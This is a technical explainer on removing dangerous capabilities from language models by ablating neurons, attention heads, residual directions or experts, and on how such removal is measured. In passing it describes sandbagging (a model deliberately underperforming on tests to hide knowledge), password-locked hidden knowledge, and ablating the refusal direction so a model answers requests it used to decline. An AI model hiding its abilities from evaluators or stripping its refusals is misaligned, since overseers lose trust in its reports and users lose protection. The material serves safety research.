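# Removing a language model's capabilities by ablating neurons, attention heads, directions or experts

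## The parts of a language model that can be removed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computations, until it predicts well. The trained model has many abilities, such as conjugating French verbs and answering questions about virology. Ablation means switching off part of the trained network, either by replacing that part's output with zero, an average or another uninformative value, or by deleting its weights. Engineers have long deleted parts of networks to make them smaller and cheaper to run, ideally without changing their performance. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, instead delete parts to remove one ability while preserving the others.

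The main reason to make capabilities removable is that some knowledge is dual-use. Knowledge of vaccine manufacturing overlaps with what someone would need to develop a biological weapon, and knowledge of computer security helps attackers as well as defenders. A developer with a single model must either offer all of this knowledge to everyone or withhold it from everyone. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes applying least privilege, a rule from computer security that gives each user only the permissions their job requires. A vaccine laboratory might then use a model with its virology knowledge intact, while the general public uses one without it.

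The problem is more serious for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs its model on its own servers can surround it with safeguards. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can remove those safeguards once the weights are public, so the developer has to deal with the hazardous knowledge inside the model before release.

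According to Pochinkov and Schoots, removing risky skills is also a precaution against misalignment, a mismatch between the model's goals and those of its user. Suppose a developer contains a system it does not trust, giving it little or no access to the outside. If the system cannot write software exploits or manipulate its overseers, it has fewer ways to do harm, whatever its goals are. The skills to remove would differ somewhat from those in the misuse case, because manipulation matters a good deal and recipes that a human accomplice would have to carry out matter less.

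Removing any of these parts requires access to the model's weights, which customers who use a model only through a company's interface don't have.

### One token's path through the network

The models covered here are transformers, which process all the tokens of a text through the same stack of layers. A lookup table first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through the layers, each of which has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

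Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the blocks so far. Researchers commonly say that a block "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, and "writes to" the stream when it adds a vector to it. Whatever one layer adds stays there for every later layer, unless some later part cancels it by adding its negative.

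Each token position has its own residual stream, and information moves between positions only through attention. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the residual stream as running vertically through the layers and attention as running horizontally across the text. An attention block has several heads, which work in parallel. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the word "creature" in a sentence about a scared, winged creature. A head computes a query vector for "creature". For that token and every earlier one, it also computes a key, which labels the available information, and a value, which holds the information itself. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of its value in the head's output. A head that specialises in adjectives would give large shares to "scared" and "winged", and would add a compressed version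 of their vectors to the stream at "creature". The model would then assign more probability to "fly" or "dart" as the next verb, and less to "stroll".

The heads in a block do not depend on one another, and the block's output is the sum of theirs, so deleting a head removes exactly one term from the sum. The other heads in that layer still compute the same outputs, but every later layer receives a changed stream. One can also delete part of a head, which usually has 64 or 128 internal dimensions. Pochinkov and Schoots call each of these dimensions an attention neuron. To delete one, they remove a row of the matrix that produces the values, the matching bias (a constant the network adds at that point), and a column of the matrix that carries the result back to the stream.

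The feed-forward block comes next, and it treats each token position separately. Its hidden units are the neurons. A neuron has a vector of input weights, *a*, and a vector of output weights, *b*, each as long as the residual stream. If *x* is the current content of the stream, the neuron's activation is

n = g(x · a)

where *g* is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron then contributes *n* times *b* to the stream, and the output of the whole block is the sum of these contributions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, relate this to a common reading of the block as a memory, in which the input weights detect a pattern and the output weights hold what the block adds when the pattern is present. To delete a neuron, Pochinkov and Schoots set its input weights,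 output weights and bias to zero. A neuron with an activation of 3 on "creature" used to add three times *b* at that position, and now adds nothing there or anywhere else. The cut is a small one, since a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Because every part adds to the same stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the model's final scores as a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token vector. This additive structure makes it possible to remove a part without rewiring the others. However, each later term depends on what earlier parts added to the stream, so the effect of a deletion can be larger or smaller than the missing term.

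### Directions and experts

Ablation can also target the residual stream. There is little reason to expect that setting one of its entries to zero, say the 417th number in the list, would isolate anything. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole stream, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so the individual entries have no special standing. Rotating the neurons would change the result, because the nonlinear function applies to each of them separately. For that reason, Ferrando and colleagues consider a single neuron more likely to mean something on its own.

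What researchers look for in the stream instead is a direction: a unit vector *r* such that the amount of *r* in the stream tracks some concept or behaviour. If *v* is the content of the stream, that amount is the dot product v · r. Removing the direction means subtracting exactly that much of it:

v′ = v − (v · r) r

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) defines directional ablation as a projection onto the space at right angles to the direction *r*. In two dimensions, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (5, 0), the amount along *r* is 3, and removing it leaves (3.2, −2.4). Both entries change, but the projection removes only one dimension of information and keeps everything at right angles to *r*. A direction has no weights of its own. Many heads and neurons, in many layers, may write along it, and the projection removes all their contributions along *r* wherever it is applied.

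Only mixture-of-experts models have experts. In these models, a layer has many parallel feed-forward blocks instead of one, and each block, called an expert, has its own neurons. A small set of weights called the router, with one row for each expert, scores every expert for the current token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process that token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The model can therefore hold far more weights than it uses on any one token. It still uses the same attention heads and residual stream for every token.

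Removing an expert deletes a complete feed-forward block, which in a large model contains thousands of neurons, along with its row in the router. The router then chooses only among the remaining experts. In principle, experts are the easiest parts to remove cleanly, because the designers have already divided the network into separable blocks. Despite the name, however, nothing in the basic design assigns a subject to each expert, and Jin and colleagues assume that hazardous and general knowledge are mixed across the experts of an ordinary pretrained model.

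### Forget sets, retain sets and two tests

To choose which neurons, heads, directions or experts to delete, researchers use a forget set, which contains examples of the ability they want to remove, and a retain set, which contains examples of the abilities they want to keep. When Pochinkov and Schoots removed programming ability, their forget set was code from GitHub and their retain set was the Pile, a large general collection of text, with most of the code filtered out. They chose which neurons to delete by comparing how active each one was on the two sets, then measured the damage on the same two kinds of data. The retain set needs as much scrutiny as the forget set, because if it contains no poetry, for example, a deletion that ruins the model's poetry will look harmless.

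Work on removing hazardous knowledge mostly measures forgetting with the same test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by experts in the relevant fields. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The test is a proxy because a public exam on how to build weapons would itself be a hazard. Its questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, and the developers removed any question that a specialist flagged as sensitive.

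WMDP tests what a model knows. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to put the pieces together into a working sequence of steps. For the forget set, they assembled research papers for biology and documents from GitHub for cybersecurity rather than reusing the test questions, because they wanted methods that remove a whole field of knowledge from a limited sample of it.

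The usual test of the abilities that should survive is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU). For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students collect 15,908 questions from freely available sources, including practice papers for professional exams. The questions cover 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, law and US history. The paper estimates that experts would get about 90% right.

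Both tests offer four options per question, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. A fall from 65% to 45% on WMDP therefore halves the model's score above chance, from 40 percentage points to 20.

The average MMLU score can miss collateral damage. MMLU's subjects include virology and computer security, which are close to what WMDP covers, so an ablation that removes too much should lower those scores first. But if a model fell from 70% to 25% on one subject and kept its scores on the other 56, its mean across subjects would drop by less than one point. The scores on these related subjects are therefore a better check than the average.

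### Other ways to withhold a capability

Ablation has several alternatives. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge behind the refused answers in the weights. An output filter is a separate program that screens the model's answers, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave it out.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some knowledge or skill. Ablation is one form of it, but most unlearning methods train the model further. The method most often used for comparison is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Li and colleagues retrain the weights of a few layers to push the model's activations on forget data toward a fixed random vector while keeping its activations on retain data close to their original values.

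Finally, a developer can leave the target data out of training. The resulting model never learned the material, so researchers can use it as a standard for judging whether a capability is really absent from another model. Roland and colleagues object that a developer who wants to offer several combinations of capabilities has to train a separate model for each.

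## What it means to remove a capability

If a developer ablates some neurons and the model's score on the biology part of WMDP falls from 65% to 27%, "the capability is gone" could mean three things. The weakest claim is that the model no longer shows the ability on this test. A stronger claim is that no prompt can elicit it, including paraphrases, translations and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The strongest is that the weights no longer hold the ability, so teaching it again takes about as much training as teaching it to a data-filtered model (one trained the same way but without the target data). A prompt that supplies the missing knowledge doesn't count against any of these claims, because the model is reading the answer instead of recalling it.

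Most published evidence supports only the weakest claim. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, find that evaluations usually count a model as having forgotten something once it stops giving the reference answer. Such evaluations don't show what information remains inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that how much a model reveals and how much it retains depend on different components, so changing the final stage, which turns internal representations into text, can stop the model from giving an answer that earlier layers still encode.

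### Capability and disposition

A capability is what a model can do when its abilities are fully drawn out, and a disposition is a tendency to use or withhold a capability. Philosophers sometimes draw the line elsewhere. *Capabilities* (2024), an ontology paper, treats a capability as a kind of disposition because it has its basis inside its bearer. For example, a student who has learned to code in C++ can lose that ability only through a physical change in her brain. This report also takes capabilities to have an internal basis, but uses "disposition" only for a model's tendency to use or withhold them.

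Refusal is a disposition rather than a capability. When researchers remove the direction in the residual stream that governs refusal, the model starts answering requests it used to decline. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) make the same distinction, objecting that ordinary tests measure a model's propensity to use its knowledge and miss hidden knowledge.

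### From a lower score to a missing capability

The step from "the score fell after the ablation" to "the capability is gone" needs four premises.

A low score can reflect unwillingness to answer or trouble with the answer format, rather than a lack of ability. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a family of models from Google DeepMind, on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter version got 26%, about chance, when scored on the letter it chose, but 32% when scored on the text of the answers. It also failed an artificial test that only required picking the option that matched a given token, so it apparently knew some answers but could not convert them into letters. The 70-billion-parameter version could, and the researchers found attention heads in it that attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it to the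 output. Ablating those heads would presumably push the model's WMDP score towards 25%, since WMDP has the same format, but leave its knowledge of biology intact. The model would lose the ability to answer lettered questions, which is not the capability the developer wanted to remove. A claim of removal therefore has to name the capability, and the developer should test it in more than one format.

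Removing a capability also requires that no other part of the network can take over. A lower score shows that the model relied on the ablated part for those questions, but another part may do the same work on other prompts or be able to learn it quickly. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each part of Chinchilla adds directly to the score of the correct answer letter. They also measured how the score changes when they replace a part's output with its output on a different question. For the two parts with the largest direct contributions, the replacement had a much smaller effect than expected. They have no satisfying explanation for this, though they suspect that backup parts distort some of their replacement results.

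Marosi and Antal (2026) give clearer evidence in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They studied small transformers that read chess games as text, one move per token. They withheld the training signal for replies to check but left those moves in the text. They then removed an eight-dimensional subspace of the model's activations through which information about attacked squares influences king moves. Teaching the model to answer check then took only 2.9% more training data than after removing a random subspace of the same size. If the skill had depended on the first subspace, the difference should have been much larger.

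The damage also has to be specific. A model that produces gibberish scores about 25% on WMDP, but it does just as badly on other tests. Even a small edit can cause this much damage. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that certain individual weights are critical to two open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, though not every model has such weights. An ablation that happened to delete one of them could look successful to anyone who ran only the forget test. A badly damaged model may also still hold the knowledge, even if no prompt can elicit it. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, retraining still brought accuracy on the forgotten facts back to a high level.

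Finally, a little retraining must not restore the ability. Marosi and Antal took chess models that had learned to answer check and made them unlearn it by gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the correct moves less likely. They then resumed ordinary training, but without any training signal for replies to check. Within 12 steps, these models again put 81–91% of the relevant probability on legal escapes rather than on moves that leave the king in danger. In models that had never received that signal, this share changed by less than three percentage points over the same steps. The unlearned skill had stayed in the weights, and training on other positions was enough to bring it back. A developer who claims only that no prompt can elicit the ability need not show that it resists retraining, but must justify the claim for prompts that nobody has tried.

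### The data-filtered model as the standard

Fast relearning does not prove that a model had a hidden capability, because a capable model learns almost anything faster than an untrained one. Relearning speed therefore needs a point of comparison. When Marosi and Antal added a missing training signal to chess models that had never had it, the models reached the target level with less than 1% of the tokens that an untrained model of the same size needs. Counting the warm-up steps before the signal was added raises the figure to between 3.1% and 7.5%.

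Comparison with a model whose training data was filtered to exclude the skill is more informative. Starting from the same score, chess models that had never been taught the skill needed 5 to 20 times more tokens to learn it than models that had lost it needed to relearn it. For subject–verb agreement in models trained on web text, the factor was only 0.8 to 2.7, but the removal methods had not reduced that skill to the never-taught level.

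The choice of data to filter out also matters. If the training data contained thousands of tutorials on writing malware and the forget set contains only 50 of them, a model retrained without those 50 would still write malware. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of those particular examples. It reserves "unlearning" for matching a model that never trained on any instance of the behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample. Removing a capability is unlearning in this sense. The paper acknowledges that usually nobody can list every instance. For very general capabilities, there may be no natural set of data to leave out, and then the standard does not apply.

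A model can also learn part of a capability from data filtered to exclude it. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which no check ever occurs. The models still learned what a good move looks like. At the first check in games they had not seen, they ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, against 68–71% for fully trained models. But they learned only part of the rule that a check makes some moves illegal. On pairs of positions where the same two moves swap legality, they preferred the legal move both times in 65–78% of pairs, depending on model size, against 93–97% for fully trained models.

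Under the data-filtered standard, a model that infers forgotten knowledge has failed only if the filtered model could not have done the same. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has forgotten that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. *GONE* (2026) measures leaks of this kind by checking whether a model can still reach a forgotten fact through paraphrases, reversed relations or chains of several facts. The standard is a fair way to judge an editing method, but a model can meet it and still be dangerous, because it may be able to rebuild a weapons capability from permitted knowledge.

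Deeb and Roger offer a definition for single facts that needs no second model. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the original weights would have been slightly different. After perfect removal, they would not differ in any predictable way. In symbols, let *Y* be the correct answer, *θ* the original weights and *U* the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete when

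I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as the choice between 1948 and 1949.

Under the mutual-information definition, an ability that appears only under some prompts still counts as present. A comment under an essay by Roger imagines an unlearning method that makes a model forget hazardous material unless the prompt contains a password. Testers without the password wouldn't find the material, but the weights would still depend on the forbidden answers, so the mutual information would not be zero. The comment adds that if the model also resisted fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset), even a retraining test would wrongly indicate that the knowledge was absent. No one can compute the mutual information for a real model, so in practice the definition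 is a target that every test only approximates.

### Facts and skills

Removal is easier to test for facts than for skills because facts can be independent of one another. Knowing when a treaty was signed does not help with the date of an unrelated earthquake. Deeb and Roger can therefore retrain a model on some of the forgotten facts without teaching it the others, then check whether the others return. They say their test does not cover capabilities such as coding, since almost any programming exercise teaches something useful for the next one.

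Roger thinks removal itself could still work for most skills, because skills depend on knowledge. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and writing recursive functions requires knowing certain patterns that current models could not easily work out from scratch.

However, what seems to be one skill may be several. Marosi and Antal trained one of their no-check models on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player cannot block by placing a piece in between. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 0.57 to 0.90 in new knight checks, but fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35, in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. For that model, "answering check" was at least two skills, and testing one would have revealed little about the other.

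### Compute ratio: a scale for removal

Removal comes in degrees, and Roland and colleagues measure it with a compute ratio. They devised it for GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), their method of training a model with parts that developers can later cut out. The measure starts from the loss, a model's average prediction error on held-out text from one subject. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data, record its loss about 100 times along the way, and fit a curve to the results:

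L(s) = A (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here *s* is the number of training steps, and the other three symbols are constants that they fit separately for each subject. Running the curve backwards, L⁻¹ converts any loss into the step at which the baseline reached it. The compute ratio is then

CR = L⁻¹(loss of the edited model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline finishes 10,000 steps with a loss of 2.0 on virology, with α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0, and an ablation raises the loss to 2.2. The baseline reached that loss at step 10,000 × (2.0/2.2)^10, or about 3,860, so the compute ratio is 0.39. The ablated model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did 39% of the way through its training. On a subject where loss falls more slowly, with α = 0.05, the same two losses would give a ratio of 0.15. For this reason, Roland and colleagues do not compare raw losses across subjects.

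Ideally the ratio would be 1 for everything the developer wants to keep and 0 for everything else, but even models trained on filtered data do not reach 0. In an experiment with children's stories, a model trained without any stories about deadlines still had a ratio of 0.65 on them, probably because predicting such stories mostly requires ordinary English. The sensible target for an ablated model is therefore 0.65 on these stories. A ratio of 0.3 would mean it was worse at them than a model trained without them, which would suggest suppression or damage rather than cleaner removal.

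Like any single score, a low ratio may also reflect knowledge that the model still has but fails to use. Roland and colleagues therefore calculate the ratio again after fine-tuning each model on 512 passages from the removed subject, about half a million tokens. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to spread its predictions evenly on the data to be forgotten, produced a low ratio at first, but the fine-tuning reversed most of the effect.

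### How strong a standard is necessary?

Fabien Roger argues for the strongest standard in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an essay that accompanied his paper with Deeb. People keep inventing jailbreaks, and a new one may extract knowledge from a model that withstands every known attack. A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that is not in the weights. RMU's record supports his argument, since Deeb and Roger note that it held up well against many automated attacks but failed against attacks that people wrote by hand.

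His other argument concerns models that might act against their developers. Such a model could deliberately do badly on a test to appear to lack the knowledge. Fine-tuning it on some of the correct answers should make it try on the rest, so Roger expects that hiding knowledge from a retraining test would be fairly hard. He would remove such models' knowledge of virology, known software vulnerabilities, and details about the AI laboratory and its staff.

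Roger accepts that removal cannot separate good from bad uses of the same knowledge, such as a student's hacking exercise and a criminal's attack. He also accepts that it cannot stop a model from rediscovering the removed knowledge or reading it in a prompt. He expects rediscovery to become easier as models improve, and does not think the approach would contain a superintelligent model.

One reader objected that the standard may be too strict, because perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a hole whose shape lets the model recover the rest from a few examples. A reply in the comments was that an attacker, or the model itself, might be able to infer the missing facts from that shape. If the edited model relearns Harry Potter much faster than a data-filtered model that never read the books, it probably still contains something useful to an attacker, whether or not that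 counts as knowledge.

A weaker standard is easiest to justify for a model that outsiders can only prompt through a company's interface, without being able to fine-tune it or access its weights. They cannot use a capability that no prompt brings out. Deeb and Roger concede that removing information from the weights is "stronger than strictly required" for safety, but they object that resistance to prompts is hard to measure and that developers tend to overestimate it. The weaker standard is thus a reasonable goal for a closed model, but a developer will find it hard to show that the model meets it. It also does not address Roger's worry about a model that withholds its abilities on purpose, and it stops being enough once the company sells fine-tuning access or someone steals the weights.

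## How a part is switched off and how the network compensates

When a developer ablates part of a model, the drop in the model's score depends on what that part did, what value replaces its output, and how later parts react to the change. Either of the last two can make the part look more or less important than it is.

The later layers still run after an ablation, so something has to stand in for the missing output. Let z(x) be the part's normal output on a text *x*, and let *x′* be another text, taken from a reference dataset. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give formulas for the usual replacements, z̃:

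- zero ablation: z̃ = 0
- mean ablation: z̃ = the average of z(x′) over the dataset
- resample ablation: z̃ = z(x′) for one randomly chosen x′

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on one text in four and 2 on the rest. Zero ablation sets it to 0 on every text, and mean ablation sets it to 3. Resample ablation sets it to 6 a quarter of the time and to 2 otherwise, whatever the current text is.

Zero ablation shows what the model does when the part adds nothing to the residual stream, and mean ablation shows what it does when the part gives the same output for every text. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues that the mean is the best general estimate of a value that the later layers don't receive. Resample ablation shows what the model does when the part has processed a different text. Each replacement is a value that the part really produces, but the results vary a lot between replacements. McGrath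 and colleagues therefore took replacements from 15 other prompts and averaged their effects.

According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference dataset. If the dataset contained only virology papers, a head that marks a text as being about virology would give much the same output on every text, so both methods would leave that output in place. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of virology therefore needs a reference dataset with plenty of text on other subjects.

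A developer can make a zero ablation permanent by deleting the part's weights, or a mean ablation permanent by deleting them and adding the part's average output to a bias. Resample ablation needs a second text every time the model runs, so it is mainly useful for measurement.

### Why zero can be an abnormal value

Zero sounds like the absence of a signal, but later layers may read it as a strong one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about which is which. Ahmad and colleagues place any replacement value *v* on a scale:

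λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here *m* is the midpoint and Δ is the activation on the partner statement minus the activation on the current one. For the true statement, Δ is −4. Its normal value of 6 gives λ = 1, the midpoint gives 0, and the false statement's value of 2 gives −1. Zero ablation gives −2, which is twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement's value. For the false statement, Δ is +4 and zero ablation gives λ = 2, which exaggerates the existing signal. In this example, zeroing the neuron pushes the model towards "false" on every statement. Mean ablation would set the neuron to about 4, the midpoint, if the reference dataset had equal numbers of true and false statements.

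How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical tasks, setting them once to zero and once to their mean activation. In models from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families, where average activations are very close to zero, the two methods caused almost identical patterns of damage, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero.

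Zeroing a part that is irrelevant to a task can also disturb later parts that matter for it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) offers this as the intuition for why zero ablation is more aggressive than mean ablation. In its experiments on cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task, more parts had to be kept with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

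However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image-recognition networks, ablating to zero did significantly less damage than ablating to the mean. This may be because units in such networks are often inactive, which would make zero their usual value and the mean an unusual one. The mean is also unusual for the neuron above that is at 6 on one text in four and at 2 on the others, since it is never at its mean of 3.

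### Centring on the most common value

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common activation instead. They sort the neuron's activations on a dataset into narrow bins and use the middle of the fullest bin, which would be about 2 for the neuron in the example. They reason that a neuron has a resting value and departs from it when the input contains something relevant. Ablation would then do harm by removing the information in those departures, and also by adding noise if the replacement is far from the resting value.

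They tested this on attention neurons, the internal dimensions of attention heads, in four transformers. Mistral 7B and OPT 1.3B predict the next token, RoBERTa fills in masked words, and ViT classifies images. They ablated randomly chosen neurons and measured how often the model's top answer was right. With half of the attention neurons ablated, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampling |
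|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9–27.0 |
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0–29.9 |
| RoBERTa | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1–24.8 |
| ViT | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Replacing a neuron's activation with any constant removes the same information, so the differences between peak, mean and zero ablation come from the noise each adds. In Mistral, zero ablation lowered accuracy by 12.0 percentage points and peak ablation by 8.8, so more than a quarter of the damage from zeroing came from the choice of value. Peak ablation's advantage is less certain in OPT, where the gap between peak and zero is about as large as the variation between random selections of neurons, and it is absent in ViT. With 90% of the neurons ablated, Mistral's accuracy fell to between 9.5% and 11.7% under all three constants. In RoBERTa the order reversed, with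 accuracy at 11.2% under zero ablation and 6.4% under peak ablation.

Resampling did far worse in the language models, but Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacements from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. McGrath and colleagues took theirs from prompts similar to the original, which should be less disruptive.

Another method replaces a part's output with the constant that minimises the model's loss, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) includes this method in its comparisons. A developer who used it to remove a capability would have to minimise the loss on the retain set, because minimising it on the forget set would tend to select constants that preserve that capability.

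### Self-repair

Even with a good replacement value, the drop in the model's score can understate what the ablated part contributed. A part's direct effect is the amount it adds directly to a token's final score, or logit. If nothing else changed, ablating the part would lower the logit by that amount.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. After the ablation its contribution is about zero, so the logit should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, later parts have made up for the other 0.3. They call this self-repair and define it as

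self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

which here is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Researchers first noticed this compensation in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. When researchers ablated them, heads in later layers, now known as backup name movers, began to copy the name instead. The label may be misleading, since Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text when nothing is ablated.

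McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla with 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they ablated one whole attention or feed-forward layer at a time by resampling, and measured the change in every later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

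They also found that some late feed-forward layers, which normally push down the logit of the model's top answer, push it down less when an earlier attention layer stops promoting that answer. This has the same effect on the final logit as a backup. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit. After ablations at layer 23, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

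An earlier hypothesis was that networks compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues rule out dropout as a necessary cause, because their Chinchilla model was trained without it and still compensated. They speculate that training may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favor redundancy, but they did not test this.

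### The part played by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads rather than whole layers, in several families of models. They used up to a million tokens of general text, which is more varied than factual prompts. Ablating many of the heads in later layers triggered self-repair, but the repair was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens, later parts of the network more than made up for the loss, and the correct token's logit rose.

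Some of this repair needs no backup at all. Before a transformer converts the final residual stream into logits, it rescales the stream by dividing it by a number proportional to its length. An ablated head often pointed in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so the stream gets shorter without it. The model then divides by a smaller number, which makes everything left in the stream count for more. For a head with nothing after it except this final normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

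change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where *S* and *S′* are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the divisor was 2% larger before the ablation. The change is then 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Rescaling alone can therefore produce the repair in the earlier example.

They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as rough. The ablation method also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, they looked at the tokens where the head mattered most. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

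Much of the repair from feed-forward layers came from a few neurons that normally oppose the ablated head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens.

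### Compensation in newer and larger models

Later work confirms that compensation occurs in newer models, but disagrees about its nature and suggests that it may weaken with size. Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false judgements in versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons gradually along the λ scale and measured how much each of 81 later units, mostly neurons and similar small components, contributed to the right answer. If a unit were a spare that switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 followed an approximately straight line:

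contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes independently of the main neurons, and γ is the strength of its link to them. A unit with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model (λ = 1) and +1 when the signal is gone (λ = 0). Its contribution rises because the signal no longer reaches it through a negative link that already existed, although it can look like a backup that switched on in response to the loss. Of the 68 units, 52 had a negative γ.

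Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely. Their evidence is narrower than that conclusion, since it comes mainly from one task and from units chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. This need not contradict the earlier figure of 30%, because setting a neuron to its value on another statement may not shorten the residual stream as removing an attention head does.

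Parts of a network also often oppose each other when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. When they removed a layer's contribution from the stream, the next layer could add some of it back, mostly early in the network. They caution that layers never receive such inputs in normal use and that a separate mechanism may add the contribution back. GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, does not show this cancelling, so the cancelling cannot explain all self-repair.

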